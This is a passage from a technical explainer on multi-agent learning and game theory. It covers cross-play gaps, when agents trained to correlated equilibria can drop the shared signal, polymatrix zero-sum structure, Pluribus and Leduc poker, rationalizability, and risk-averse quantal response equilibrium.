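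Researchers usually measure this problem by training several agents with the same code and different random seeds, then subtracting the average score of mixed pairs (cross-play) from the average score of agents with their own partners (self-play). A small gap suggests that the agents do not depend on private conventions. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, asked whether changing only the seed is too easy a test, since a real partner would come from someone else's code. They wrote 22 implementations of Other-Play, a method that discourages arbitrary choices between equivalent options, for the memory game Yokai, and kept the 11 that played well enough. Agents scored 4.89 with partners from the same implementation and 4.85 with partners from different ones, a difference well within the margin of error.

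So changing the seed seems to be a fair substitute for changing the programmer, at least for one method in one game and among agents that were already competent. It is not a substitute for changing the method, as is clear from the Hanabi scores. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge (2025)*, which supplied the bots that learned from human games, has a name for each case. "Zero-shot coordination" tests an agent with new partners that learned with the same algorithm. "Ad-hoc teamplay" allows partners that learned in any way, which is what an agent on a public road would face.

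Averages can also be misleading. In the coordination game, half the mixed pairs score 1 and half score 0, so no pair scores the average of 1/2. Wolski and colleagues found that cross-play scores tend to cluster around several values in this way, so a handful of runs can easily miss a cluster.

Chirra and colleagues also tested Overcooked V2, where two agents prepare dishes in a shared kitchen. Across six kitchen layouts, agents trained by plain self-play averaged between 145 and 195 points with their own partners and between −81 and 40 with partners from other runs. The researchers also asked four language models to write programs that could work with unknown partners. These programs averaged between 120 and 218 points with programs from other runs of the same model. When asked instead for the best possible score with a copy, the stronger models wrote programs with higher scores and a larger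 gap. The gap therefore depends heavily on what the designer asks for.

Separate runs of one language model share the same pretraining, though. Chirra and colleagues note that this shared knowledge may help the programs coordinate, much as Aumann's two players could coordinate because they went to the same business school. Programs written by different models also worked together well, but those models were trained on much of the same text. None of the partners was a person. The bots from human games are a proxy, and Chirra and colleagues warn against reading their results as evidence of safe or effective coordination with people.

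### Does Nash equilibrium do any better?

Mismatched conventions and hostile opponents can also hurt agents that play Nash equilibrium strategies, which have no guaranteed payoff outside two-player zero-sum games. The players who score 0 in the two-action coordination game are both playing Nash strategies, and so is the third player in Moreno and Wooders's game.

In MacQueen and Wright's game Offense-Defense, the marginal policies of every CCE form a Nash equilibrium, so nothing is lost by removing the signal, but player 0's equilibrium policy can still be unsafe. Player 0 can relax or defend, and players 1 and 2 can each attack player 0 or attack each other. An attack on someone who is not fighting back transfers an amount $\beta$ from the victim to the attacker. Player 0 relaxing while the other two attack each other is a Nash equilibrium in which all three get 0. If only player 1 switches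 to attacking player 0, it gains $\beta$ from player 0 and loses $\beta$ to player 2. If both switch, each gains $\beta$ and player 0 loses $2\beta$. Defending would have guaranteed player 0 its equilibrium payoff of 0.

A Nash equilibrium is already a product distribution, so the players' separate policies reproduce it exactly, with the same payoffs and incentives, even on machines that are never connected. With a CE or CCE, running the agents' separate policies without the shared signal can lower everyone's payoff and give the agents a reason to deviate, even if their partners stay the same.

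The concepts also differ in whether the extracted actions are best responses. Each action in a Nash strategy is a best response to what the other players actually do. An action that a CE recommends is a best response to the belief about the other players that the recommendation justifies. An action in a CCE need not be a best response to any belief, and in the 4×4 game none of the CCE's actions are.

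The guarantee for two-player zero-sum games applies to exact equilibria, so it also needs some care in practice. In their 2021 work, Bakhtin and colleagues trained a DORA agent for a two-player version of Diplomacy, and it beat top human players, scoring 87% over 26 games. They then trained a new agent solely to exploit it, and this agent won 90.5% of the time. Against an equilibrium strategy, no opponent could average better than an even score over the two sides. A team that relies on the minimax guarantee should also test its agent against an opponent trained to exploit it, since a win rate against people does not reveal this weakness.

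Morrill, Sarfati and colleagues (2020) point out in *Hindsight and Sequential Rationality of Correlated Play* that a security strategy is chosen as if all the other players were colluding against the agent, which can make it far too pessimistic. In the 4×4 game, the strategy that guarantees 1.5 never earns more than that, while two players who both settle on action 1 earn 3 each.

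## Testing whether a game allows the signal to be dropped

Agents trained to a joint distribution may be able to do without the signal. A direct test is to have each player draw independently from its marginal policy and compute the most that anyone could gain by switching to one fixed action. In rock-paper-scissors with the device that always ties, this gain is zero, because both marginal policies play each move a third of the time. With Moulin and Vial's diagonal, independent draws give each player 2.11 on average, but the row player could get 2.67 by always playing top, so the players need the signal.

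The direct check covers only one distribution, and another training run in the same game may end at a different CCE. In some games, the payoffs alone guarantee that the marginal policies of every CCE form a Nash equilibrium. Kalogiannis and Panageas (2023), in *Zero-sum Polymatrix Markov Games*, call this property equilibrium collapse. A tester can check for it before training, most easily in a two-player game.

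### Two players with opposite payoffs

Take a two-player zero-sum game and a joint distribution with a CCE gap of at most $\epsilon$. Let $u$ be the row player's payoff, $V$ its average under the device, and $\hat x$ and $\hat y$ the two marginal policies. Neither player gains more than $\epsilon$ by refusing the device, so for every row strategy $x$ and every column strategy $y$,

$$u(x,\hat y)\le V+\epsilon,\qquad u(\hat x,y)\ge V-\epsilon.$$

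The second inequality holds because the column player's gain is the row player's loss. Neither inequality involves the signal, because a player who refuses the device faces only the other player's marginal policy.

Setting $y=\hat y$ in the second inequality shows that the row player earns at least $V-\epsilon$ when both players play independently from the marginals. By the first inequality, the row player can earn at most $V+\epsilon$ by deviating, a gain of at most $2\epsilon$. The same argument works for the column player, so the marginal policies form a $2\epsilon$-approximate Nash equilibrium.

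The marginal policies also secure the value of the game, $v$, to within $2\epsilon$. The row player has a strategy that earns at least $v$ against any column strategy, including $\hat y$, so $v\le V+\epsilon$. The marginal policy $\hat x$ earns at least $V-\epsilon\ge v-2\epsilon$ against any opponent. A rock-paper-scissors agent whose training ended with a CCE gap of 0.01 therefore loses at most 0.02 per round on average against any opponent, with or without a signal.

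The tester adds the two payoffs in each cell of the table and checks that every cell has the same total. That total can be any constant, because subtracting it from one player's payoffs makes each cell sum to zero without changing either player's incentives.

Some games that are not constant-sum can be made so without changing their equilibria. The CCE inequalities compare a player's payoffs while the other player's actions stay fixed, so adding to a player's payoff an amount that depends only on the other player's action changes no CCE and no Nash equilibrium. For example, suppose two players spend effort to win shares of a prize worth 1. If we add each player's cost of effort to the other's payoff, the payoffs always total 1. The marginal policies of any CCE in this contest are therefore a Nash equilibrium, and the players can drop the signal.

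However, the security guarantee does not carry over, because the added amounts change how badly an opponent can hurt a player. In one of Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg's examples, two players divide a prize worth 1 in proportion to their effort, and each player's effort is subtracted from their payoff. In equilibrium, both exert 1/4 and earn 1/4. If one raises their effort to 1, the other gets a fifth of the prize and a payoff of −0.05. A player who exerts almost no effort can lose only that small amount.

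### Many players, one pair at a time

With three or more players, the signal cannot always be dropped just because the payoffs sum to a constant. For example, Chicken becomes zero-sum if we add a bystander who absorbs the drivers' gains and losses, but the drivers still need a shared signal, such as a traffic light, to coordinate. This game lacks a pairwise structure, meaning that its payoffs can't be split into payoffs from two-player games.

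A polymatrix game is a network of two-player games. Each player chooses one action, uses it in every game with a neighbour, and receives the sum of the payoffs. In a payoff table with this structure, if one player keeps the same action while another switches, the first player's payoff must change by the same amount whatever the remaining players do. The bystander's payoffs fail this test because, when the row driver goes straight instead of swerving, they rise by 3 if the column driver swerves and by 9 if the column driver goes straight.

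Cai, Candogan and colleagues proved in *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games* (2016) that in polymatrix games with a constant total payoff, the marginal policies of every CCE form a Nash equilibrium. In one of their examples, each of several evaders picks an exit, and each of several inspectors checks one exit in their own area. An inspector wins a point for every evader they catch, and every evader who escapes wins a point. The total payoff always equals the number of evaders, although the payoffs within a single pair of players do not have a constant total.

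MacQueen and Wright give a version for approximate equilibria. Let $\mu$ be a joint distribution with a CCE gap of at most $\epsilon$, let $s$ be its marginal policies, and let $c$ be the constant total. Because payoffs come from pairs, a player who always plays $b$ cares how often each opponent plays each action, but not how the opponents' actions go together:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\bigl[u_i(b,a_{-i})\bigr]=u_i(b,s_{-i}).$$

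The CCE condition limits the left side to player $i$'s payoff under the device plus $\epsilon$. Adding this up over all $n$ players gives

$$\sum_i\max_b u_i(b,s_{-i})\;\le\;\sum_i\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}[u_i(a)]+n\epsilon\;=\;c+n\epsilon\;=\;\sum_i u_i(s)+n\epsilon.$$

The players' possible gains from leaving independent play therefore add up to at most $n\epsilon$. None of these gains is negative, so no player can gain more than $n\epsilon$, which is 0.1 for ten agents with a CCE gap of 0.01. The proof also shows why averaging each agent's behaviour separately is safe in these games, as it is in two-player zero-sum games.

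Cai and colleagues show that other convenient properties of two-player zero-sum games can fail with three players, a, b and c. Player a always shows heads. Player b wins a penny from a if their coins differ and a penny from c if their coins match, and otherwise loses a penny to that player. Player c gets 1 in a Nash equilibrium where b shows tails and c shows heads, but 0 in another where b tosses a fair coin and c still shows heads. Player c's safest strategy is to toss a fair coin, but no Nash equilibrium includes it, because b would respond by always showing tails to beat a, and c would then do better by always showing heads.

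Policies from different equilibria may not form an equilibrium when combined, either. In another of their examples, player a wins by matching b, b by matching c, and c by matching a. Everyone showing heads is a Nash equilibrium, and so is everyone showing tails. If a comes from a training run that settled on tails while b and c come from one that settled on heads, c loses 2 and could have won 2 by showing tails. Agents in a game like this can do without a signal as long as they keep the partners they trained with.

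### Games with only one CCE

If a game has only one CCE, that CCE must be the game's Nash equilibrium, because every Nash equilibrium is also a CCE. A shared signal then cannot change what the players do in equilibrium.

Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg found exactly when this happens. A game has a single CCE, in which everyone always plays their part of one joint action $a^*$, if and only if there are positive weights $w_i$ such that

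$$\sum_i w_i\bigl[u_i(a)-u_i(a_i^*,a_{-i})\bigr]<0\qquad\text{for every joint action }a\ne a^*.$$

The bracket is player $i$'s payoff at $a$ minus the payoff from switching alone to $a_i^*$. If a device sometimes picks anything other than $a^*$, the weighted sum is negative on average. At least one player would then do better by refusing the device and always playing $a_i^*$, so the device's distribution is not a CCE. The converse is harder to prove and relies on the minimax theorem.

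Their parking example shows that $a^*$ need not consist of dominant actions. Two drivers each decide whether to pay 1 for parking or to park illegally at one of three spots on a loop. An inspector starts at a random spot, walks round the loop and fines the first offender found. Suppose the fine is 2.5. A driver who parks illegally just after another offender on the inspector's route is fined a third of the time and loses 0.83 on average, so paying is not always best. But two offenders together lose 2.5, and each could have paid 1 instead, so the sum with equal weights is 2 − 2.5 = −0.5. If only one driver offends, the sum is 1 − 2.5 = −1.5. The only CCE is therefore for both drivers to pay.

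The inequality also bounds the effect of imperfect training. If the weighted sum is at most $-m$ at every joint action other than $a^*$, a distribution with a CCE gap of $\epsilon$ puts total probability at most $\epsilon\sum_i w_i/m$ on those joint actions. In the parking game this bound is $4\epsilon$, so with a gap of 0.01 both drivers pay at least 96% of the time. Because the inequality is strict, it still holds if the errors in the payoffs are small enough.

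Moulin and Vial's game fails the test, although (top, left) is its only correlated equilibrium. At (middle, centre), the row player gets 6 more than by returning to top, and the column player gets 2 less than by returning to left. At (bottom, right), the two players' numbers are swapped. No pair of weights makes the weighted sum of the two differences negative at both outcomes, which is consistent with the diagonal device being a second CCE.

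A designer who controls some of the payoffs can create a game that passes the test. In Chicken, suppose the column driver is on a side road and pays a fine of 1.5 for going straight. Weights of 1 for the row driver and 5 for the column driver then satisfy the inequality, and the only CCE is that the row driver goes and the column driver yields. The fine acts as a right-of-way rule, so the drivers no longer need a traffic light, but the column driver now always gets 2.

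Games with a single CCE are uncommon. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg prove that if a game's only CCE involves any randomness, exactly two players randomise, over two actions each, in a game like matching pennies. Rock-paper-scissors has many CCEs, but their marginal policies are all the same Nash equilibrium, so a game can have many CCEs and still not need the signal. A unique CCE does prevent separate training runs from settling on different conventions.

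### Why a Nash policy may still be unsafe

None of this protects an agent from partners who leave the equilibrium. The row driver on the priority road gets 7 if the driver on the side road yields and 0 otherwise. In the parking game, by contrast, a driver who pays loses 1 whatever the other driver does.

In Offense-Defense, the three-player game described earlier, the payoffs have a constant total and the game splits into two-player games, so the players never need a signal. Player 0 can still lose $2\beta$ by playing its equilibrium strategy. This risk arises because player 1 could take $\beta$ by attacking in its game with player 0, and refrains only because of what it would lose in its separate game with player 2.

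MacQueen and Wright call a set of strategies $\gamma$-subgame stable if no player could gain more than $\gamma$ by changing strategy in any of the pairwise games, taken on its own. The equilibrium in Offense-Defense is $\gamma$-subgame stable exactly when $\gamma$ is at least $\beta$.

Cai and colleagues show that any polymatrix game whose payoffs have a constant total can be rewritten, without changing anyone's payoff, so that each pair's payoffs also have a constant total. Within a pair, an opponent's gain is then the agent's loss. If each of the $n-1$ opponents could gain at most $\gamma$, together they can lower the agent's payoff by at most $(n-1)\gamma$. Colluding does not let them exceed this limit, because each opponent affects the agent only through its own pairwise game. In Offense-Defense the limit is $2\beta$, which is exactly what player 0 can lose.

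Few real games have this structure exactly, so MacQueen and Wright also measure how far a game is from it. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference, for any player and any joint action, between the real payoffs and those of an approximating polymatrix game with a constant total. The vulnerability of a marginal policy from any CCE, which is how far its payoff can fall when the other players change, is then at most

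$$(n-1)\gamma+2\delta.$$

The bound $\gamma$ must now hold at every approximate Nash equilibrium of the approximating game, with a tolerance of $2n\delta$, where $n$ is the number of players. The term $2\delta$ appears because the agent's real equilibrium payoff may be $\delta$ higher than in the approximating game, and its real worst case $\delta$ lower.

In the real game, the marginal policies of any CCE form a Nash equilibrium up to an error of $2(n+1)\delta$, so if $\delta$ is small, players can drop the signal as long as they keep the same partners. Changing partners safely also requires a small $\gamma$.

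### What it costs to find the two numbers

A linear program finds the smallest $\delta$ by searching over all possible pairwise payoffs. For ten agents with five actions each, there are only 2,250 pairwise payoffs to set, but about 195 million constraints, two for each agent and joint action.

A quick calculation can rule out many games first. In the approximating game the total payoff never changes, and each player's payoff differs from the real one by at most $\delta$, so the highest and lowest totals in the real game differ by at most $2n\delta$. In Chicken these totals are 12 and 0, so $\delta$ is at least 3. The bound on what a driver can gain by leaving independent play is then at least 18, which is useless because no payoff exceeds 7.

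Finding $\gamma$ seems harder, since it concerns every Nash equilibrium of the approximating game. In games that have exactly the pairwise structure, the marginal policies of every CCE form a Nash equilibrium, so MacQueen and Wright use linear programs to search over the CCEs instead of listing the Nash equilibria. Each program finds the CCE that gives a chosen player the strongest incentive to switch to a chosen action in a chosen pair. The ten-agent example needs 450 such programs, each with almost ten million variables.

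### Poker and Hanabi

A game may fit the pairwise structure badly as a whole and still fit it well for the strategies that trained agents play. MacQueen and Wright's card game Bad Card is an example. One of three players gets a bad card and may bet anyway. This player wins only if both opponents fold, so one opponent's decision to fold matters only if the other also folds. No sum of pairwise payoffs can reproduce this. But folding a good card is a dominated action, and removing it leaves a game with exactly the pairwise structure.

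In their experiments, they therefore look for a game that approximates the original only on the strategies that self-play produces. The resulting limit on losses applies to opponents trained the same way, not to hostile ones.

They test this on a three-player version of Leduc poker, a small game with eight cards, two betting rounds, one private card per player and one public card. They train with CFR+, a faster variant of counterfactual regret minimisation, starting from random initial values. Each decomposition uses the strategies from 30 CFR+ runs, which give 27,000 match-ups. They then use gradient descent to search for pairwise payoffs that make both $\delta$ and $\gamma$ small. They repeat the procedure 30 times with new strategies, for 900 training runs in total.

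| Across the 30 decompositions | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|
| $\delta$, misfit to the pairwise structure | 0.009 | 0.006 to 0.021 |
| $\gamma$, largest gain within one pair | 0.004 | 0.003 to 0.009 |
| Limit on vulnerability, divided by measured vulnerability | 2.51 | 1.89 to 3.05 |

With three players the limit is $2\gamma+2\delta$, or about 0.026 on average, and the measured losses were around 0.01. The trained strategies were also close to a Nash equilibrium without any signal. No player could gain more than 0.013 by deviating, while a 2010 study of the same game found a gap of 0.130 with the original algorithm.

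However, the strategies were not very different from one another. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, the play of the two most different profiles in each decomposition differed by 0.21 to 0.26. The decomposition with the most varied strategies also had the highest vulnerability, so a more varied group of opponents might produce larger losses.

The decomposition also takes more computation than is needed to find out how these agents do against one another. A tester who already has the 30 sets of strategies can play them against each other, as MacQueen and Wright did to measure the vulnerability. The decomposition is more useful for explaining why the losses are small and for suggesting which structure to look for in a larger game.

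Their toy version of Hanabi gives the opposite result. The decomposition found $\delta=0.5$ and $\gamma$ close to 0, so the limit on vulnerability is 1, which matches the loss when runs with opposite signals meet. Either all three players get 1 or all get 0, so the total payoff varies between 0 and 3, and this alone means $\delta$ must be at least 3/6. The small $\gamma$ is not reassuring, because the fitted game gives everyone 0.5 whatever happens, so nobody could gain by changing strategy.

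### Pluribus and an untested explanation

Pluribus, built by Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook to play six-player no-limit Texas hold 'em, is the best-known agent to succeed without a guarantee of this kind. In 2019 it beat professionals over 10,000 hands, playing five at a time from a group of 13 who had each won more than a million dollars at poker. In a second experiment, two leading professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus and lost. The first experiment is more relevant here because a single agent faced five strangers.

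Facebook AI pointed out that earlier successes, in games such as chess, Go and two-player poker, all involved two players or two teams with opposite interests, where the minimax guarantee applies. MacQueen and Wright conjecture that self-play works in multiplayer Texas hold 'em because good players, human or trained, stay in a part of the game that is close to a subgame-stable polymatrix game with a constant total payoff. Poker meets the constant-total condition because every chip one player wins comes from another. It is unknown whether poker is close enough to pairwise, because the full game is too large for their method.

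The Leduc poker experiment supports the conjecture only weakly, because the game has eight cards and the experiment used a single training algorithm. There are also simpler explanations for Pluribus's results. The professionals were not colluding against it, and it was probably better at poker than they were. Pluribus also searches for better moves during a hand, so its results don't come from a fixed policy extracted from self-play.

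### Games with states

The proof for two-player zero-sum games carries over to Markov games. Kalogiannis and Panageas show that if a joint policy has a CCE gap of $\epsilon$, its marginal policies form a Nash equilibrium up to $2\epsilon$. The theorem requires the joint policy to draw a new joint action at each step, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and step. It therefore does not cover V-learning's reconstructed policy, for which Jin and colleagues give a separate proof.

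With more players, correlation can also affect which state comes next. Suppose the next state depends on whether players 1 and 2 choose the same action. A shared signal can make them match every time, but if they sample independently from their marginal policies, they may match only half the time. Dropping the signal then changes the distribution of future states that player 3 faces, even if every immediate payoff is a sum of pairwise payoffs.

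Kalogiannis and Panageas rule this out by assuming that a single player controls the transition in each state, though the player can differ between states. The chance of reaching each next state then depends only on that player's marginal policy. If the payoffs in every state also form a zero-sum polymatrix game, the marginal policies of every CCE form a Nash equilibrium, by the same steps as in the payoff-table proof. They show that the result can fail if two or more players control the transition in the same state.

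A game with a single controller may still need the signal if it doesn't meet the condition on payoffs. Farina and colleagues give a two-player example in which one player controls every transition. In one state, the other player earns 1 for matching the controller's action, and the controller earns 1 whenever the other player picks action 1. A device picks (0, 0) with probability 4/5 and (1, 1) with probability 1/5, so the players always match, and neither gains by refusing to follow it.

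If they draw independently from their marginal policies, they match only 17 times in 25. The second player would match 20 times in 25 by always playing 0. After discounting, this deviation gains 9/80, or about 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both of the controller's actions lead to the same next state here, so the failure comes entirely from the payoffs.

### A checklist

The table lists the tests roughly in order of cost. Here $\epsilon$ is the CCE gap that training reached.

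| Property of the game | How to check it | What the team may do if it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Two players, constant total payoff | Add two numbers in each cell | Drop the signal and face any opponent, with a payoff within $2\epsilon$ of the value |
| Highest and lowest total payoffs are close | Add up the payoffs in each cell | Nothing yet, but a large difference makes the bounds that use $\delta$ useless |
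| Pairwise payoffs, constant total | Compare payoff changes across the table | Drop the signal and keep the same partners, with gains from deviating of at most $n\epsilon$ |
| Only one CCE, without randomness | One inequality per joint action, plus a linear program for the weights (equal weights if the game is symmetric) | Drop the signal and mix agents from different no-regret runs |
| Small $\delta$ | One linear program with two constraints per player and joint action | Drop the signal and keep the same partners, with gains from deviating of at most $2(n+1)\delta$ at an exact CCE |
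| Small $\delta$ and $\gamma$ | One more linear program per action of each player in each pair | Face any opponents, with a loss of at most $(n-1)\gamma+2\delta$ |
| Small $\delta$ and $\gamma$ on trained strategies | Many training runs and a fitted game | Face opponents trained in the same way, with the same limit on losses |
| Markov game with pairwise zero-sum payoffs and one controller in each state | Check the payoffs and transitions in every state | Drop the signal and keep the same partners, if the device makes a new draw at each step |

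A game that fails all of these tests may still have some CCEs whose marginal policies work well without the signal, and the direct check shows whether a particular training run reached one. Chicken fails early because its total payoff is far from constant and it has more than one CCE. A team training drivers for it can keep the traffic light, change the payoffs, for example with a right-of-way rule, or train for a different target.

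## Choosing another training target when no signal will be available

If a game fails the structural tests, and the team can neither keep the signal nor change the payoffs, the agents need a training target other than a CE or CCE. To choose one, the team can assume that the other players are rational, that they are trying to hurt the agent, or that they behave roughly as the training partners did. It can also assume nothing about them and let the agent keep learning after deployment.

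### Excluding actions that no rational player would use

Rationalizable actions are those that survive repeated deletion of strictly dominated actions, so each is a best response to some belief under which the other players are also rational. An exact CE includes only rationalizable actions, while a CCE can consist entirely of dominated ones, as in the 4×4 game. But training reaches only approximate equilibria, and *Multi-Agent Learning for Iterative Dominance Elimination* (Wu, Xu and Yao, 2022) shows that even an approximate CE can consist of actions that are not rationalizable.

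They call their example Diamond in the Rough. With three actions each and a penalty of 10, it looks like this:

| | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 | Column plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row plays 1** | 1, 1 | 1, −10 | 1, −10 |
| **Row plays 2** | 2, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, −10 |
| **Row plays 3** | −10, 1 | 3, 2 | 3, 3 |

The row player always earns more from action 2 than from action 1. Once the row player has dropped action 1, the column player also earns more from 2 than from 1. After the column player drops action 1, the row player earns more from 3 than from 2, and once the row player drops action 2, so does the column player. Only (3, 3) is left, which is the best outcome for both. With $K$ actions each, this takes $2K-2$ deletions.

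The used-car market in George Akerlof's model unravels in the same way. Buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad pay at most the average value, so the owners of the best cars leave. The average then falls and the owners of the next-best cars leave, until only the worst cars are for sale.

With ten actions each, the only exact CE is (10, 10), but a device can come very close to a CE without ever recommending (10, 10). For example, it could pick (1, 1) once in 100 million rounds. The row player would do better to play 2 in that round, but would gain only $10^{-8}$ per round on average. The device could also pick (2, 1) eleven times as often as (1, 1). A column player told "1" would gain 1 by playing 2 if the row player is on 2, but lose 11 if the row player is on 1, so obeying is still worthwhile. In the same way, (2, 1) allows the device to pick (2, 2) twelve times as often as (2, 1). After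 seven such steps it reaches (5, 4), and (5, 5) can take the remaining probability. The CE gap is $10^{-8}$, yet nobody plays an action above 5, and each player averages less than half of the 10 available at (10, 10). Wu and colleagues calculate that the best swap-regret algorithm of the time needed $10^{13}$ rounds to guarantee a gap this small.

Standard learners eventually drop such actions, but the time this takes can be exponential in the number of actions, $K$. Wu and colleagues prove this for a family of algorithms that includes Hedge and fictitious play, with learning rates that never increase and a penalty of at least $3K^2$. With probability at least 1/4, one of the two players puts essentially no weight on its equilibrium action for the first $3^{K-2}$ rounds, which is 387 million rounds when $K = 20$.

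The delay occurs because an action looks good until the opponent stops playing the action that made it good. By then the first action's score has grown in proportion to the time elapsed, and the learner needs proportionally more time to bring it down. Each deletion therefore multiplies the elapsed time by a constant factor. In a simulation with twenty actions and $10^8$ rounds, the standard algorithms completed only five or six of the 38 deletions.

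Wu and colleagues' algorithm steadily reduces the weight of old payoffs. It removes the dominated actions in a number of rounds that grows only polynomially, and this guarantee covers the last policy as well as the average. However, the remaining actions need not form an equilibrium.

Wang, Kong and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Rationalizable Equilibria in Multiplayer Games*, achieve both. They count an action as dominated if some alternative beats it by at least $\Delta$ against everything the others may still play. Their algorithm for a CCE has three stages:

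1. Each player starts with any action, tries every alternative against the others' current actions and moves to the best one. The players repeat this $L$ times, where $L$ is the number of rounds of deletion that the game needs. A best response to actions that survive $l$ rounds survives at least $l+1$, so the final actions survive them all.
2. All players run Hedge from that starting point. Early on, they use a high learning rate and average each payoff over many plays to reduce noise. While the others stick to rationalizable actions, a dominated action falls behind by about $\Delta$ per round, and the high learning rate keeps its probability negligible from the start.
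3. Each player removes every action whose probability is below a small threshold.

In the ten-action game, the first stage reaches (10, 10) in at most 18 rounds of best responses.

For $N$ players with $A$ actions each, the algorithm needs about $LNA/\Delta^2+NA/\epsilon^2$ plays to find a rationalizable CCE with a gap of $\epsilon$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. A version for CE replaces the second term with $NA^2/\min(\Delta^2,\epsilon^2)$. Identifying all the rationalizable actions first would take far more plays. Wang and colleagues prove that even checking whether a single action is rationalizable can take a number of plays that grows exponentially with the number of players. For ten agents with five actions each and $\Delta=0.1$, the first stage takes at most about 200,000 plays, while testing every joint action would take almost ten billion.

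Training for rationalizability gives a lone agent little protection. Each of its actions is a reasonable reply to some rational partner, but may not be a reasonable reply to the partner it meets, so two such drivers can still crash in Chicken. The algorithm's output is also an average over training rounds, which the agents can reproduce only with a shared random draw. The exception is a game where deleting the actions that aren't rationalizable leaves a single outcome, such as Diamond in the Rough, because the agents can play that outcome without a signal. In other games, a team should require rationalizability in addition to another target.

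### Preparing for the worst

A maximin policy, or security strategy, earns at least the agent's security value whatever the other players do. If the game is given as a payoff table, a linear program can find this policy, with one constraint for each combination of the other players' actions. For ten agents with five actions each, the program has six unknowns and about two million constraints. In a larger game, a team can train the agent against a single adversary that controls all the other players and earns minus the agent's payoff. This is a two-player zero-sum game, so the agent can use its average policy from self-play without a signal.

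In Stag Hunt, this safety can mean a lower payoff. Two hunters each go after a stag or a hare. If both hunt stag, each gets 4. A hare hunter always gets 2, and a lone stag hunter gets 0. The maximin policy is to hunt hare, even with a partner who has hunted stag every day for a year, so the agent gets 2 when it could probably get 4. Maximin can also make an agent useless. If a car has to assume that every other car may try to ram it, its best policy may be to stay parked.

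Maximin play makes sense against actually hostile opponents, or in a single encounter where one bad outcome is unacceptable. It gives up too much payoff when partners merely differ from those in training.

### Limiting the adversary

Risk-averse quantal response equilibrium (RQE), which Mazumdar and colleagues introduced in the paper that lists the drawbacks of CE and CCE, is less extreme. Each agent still imagines an adversary who changes the other players' behaviour, but the adversary pays a price for every change. Let $x_i$ be the agent's strategy, $x_{-i}$ the others' independent strategies and $U_i$ the agent's expected payoff. The risk-adjusted payoff is

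$$W_i(x_i,x_{-i})=\min_{p}\Bigl[U_i(x_i,p)+\tfrac1\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(p,x_{-i})\Bigr].$$

Here $p$ is any joint behaviour of the other players, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far $p$ is from $x_{-i}$. A larger $\tau$ reduces the adversary's penalty for moving away from $x_{-i}$, so the agent is more cautious. The agent maximises $W_i$ plus $\epsilon$ times the entropy of its own strategy. The entropy term models bounded rationality: the agent usually picks good actions but sometimes picks worse ones. An RQE is a set of independent strategies in which no player can raise its own total by changing only its own strategy.

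An RQE approaches a Nash equilibrium when $\epsilon$ and $\tau$ both go to zero, and maximin play when $\epsilon$ goes to zero and $\tau$ goes to infinity (Qu, Lanzetti et al., 2026, *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*).

In Stag Hunt, if the partner hunts stag 90% of the time, hunting stag earns 3.6 on average, but with $\tau=1$ its risk-adjusted payoff is only 2.15, barely more than the 2 from hunting hare. Ignoring the entropy term, an agent hunts stag only if its partner does so with probability at least $1/(1+e^{-2\tau})$. This threshold is 50% without risk aversion, 88% for $\tau=1$ and 98% for $\tau=2$.

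The definition also tells a lone agent what it can expect from a new partner. Because $W_i$ is a minimum over all behaviours $p$,

$$U_i(x_i,p)\;\ge\;W_i(x_i,x_{-i})-\tfrac1\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(p,x_{-i})\quad\text{for every }p.$$

If the stag hunter with $\tau=1$ meets a partner who hunts stag only half the time, the divergence is 0.51, so the agent earns at least 1.64 on average. It actually earns 2. The bound weakens as partners behave less like those in training, and it disappears if they do something the training partners never did. Bounded rationality helps because it makes the training partners try every action occasionally.

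### Why this equilibrium is easy to compute

Finding a Nash equilibrium is hard in general, but Mazumdar and colleagues prove that no-regret learners can find an RQE in any finite game if the agents are risk-averse and random enough. The proof doubles the number of players by turning each imagined adversary into a real player. An adversary loses whatever payoff its player gains, and the adversary's penalty counts in the player's favour. Both therefore cancel in the sum of all the objectives, leaving only the terms for randomness.

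This gives the enlarged game the equilibrium-collapse property, so each agent can run its own average policy without a signal.

The argument works only if the players' randomness outweighs the curvature of the KL penalty. For two players, and with a logarithmic randomness term instead of entropy, the condition is

$$\epsilon_1\tau_1\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\epsilon_2\tau_2}.$$

The payoffs do not appear in the condition, so the same parameters work in every game. The condition excludes the region near Nash equilibrium, where all the parameters are small. If the two agents have the same parameters, an agent that nearly always plays its best action has to be very cautious, and an agent with little caution has to play very randomly. The condition becomes stricter as the number of players grows.

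Mazumdar and colleagues also compare RQE with human play in 13 laboratory versions of matching pennies with uneven payoffs. With parameters inside the tractable range, RQE matches people's average strategies to within 1%. But each game has only two frequencies to match, one per player, and the researchers chose the parameters separately for each game from the four available. The result shows that RQE can describe human play, but not that it can predict play in a new game.

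*Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* (Zhang and Mazumdar, 2025) gives conditions under which a two-player game has only one RQE. Under further conditions on the parameters and on how strongly the agents discount the future, a form of Q-learning converges in games without a fixed end, where even a stationary CCE is hard to find in general. *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion* (2026) uses actor-critic training for the same target, with one model choosing actions and another estimating their value.

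If there is only one RQE, separate training runs cannot settle on different conventions, but the agents also cannot coordinate on an arbitrary convention. In the game where two players get 1 for choosing the same action, swapping the actions' names changes nothing, so in a unique RQE each player must choose each action half the time. The players then average 1/2, no more than maximin play guarantees.

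### What risk aversion did in trained agents

*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) extends RQE to games with too many states to list. Its algorithm estimates each agent's future payoff as a weighted sum of known features of the state and the joint action. Before each episode, it works backward from the last step, fitting the weights to past data, adding a bonus for rarely tried situations and computing an approximate RQE for each state it needs. Over $K$ episodes, total regret on the risk-adjusted objective grows in proportion to $\sqrt K$, plus a term for approximation errors.

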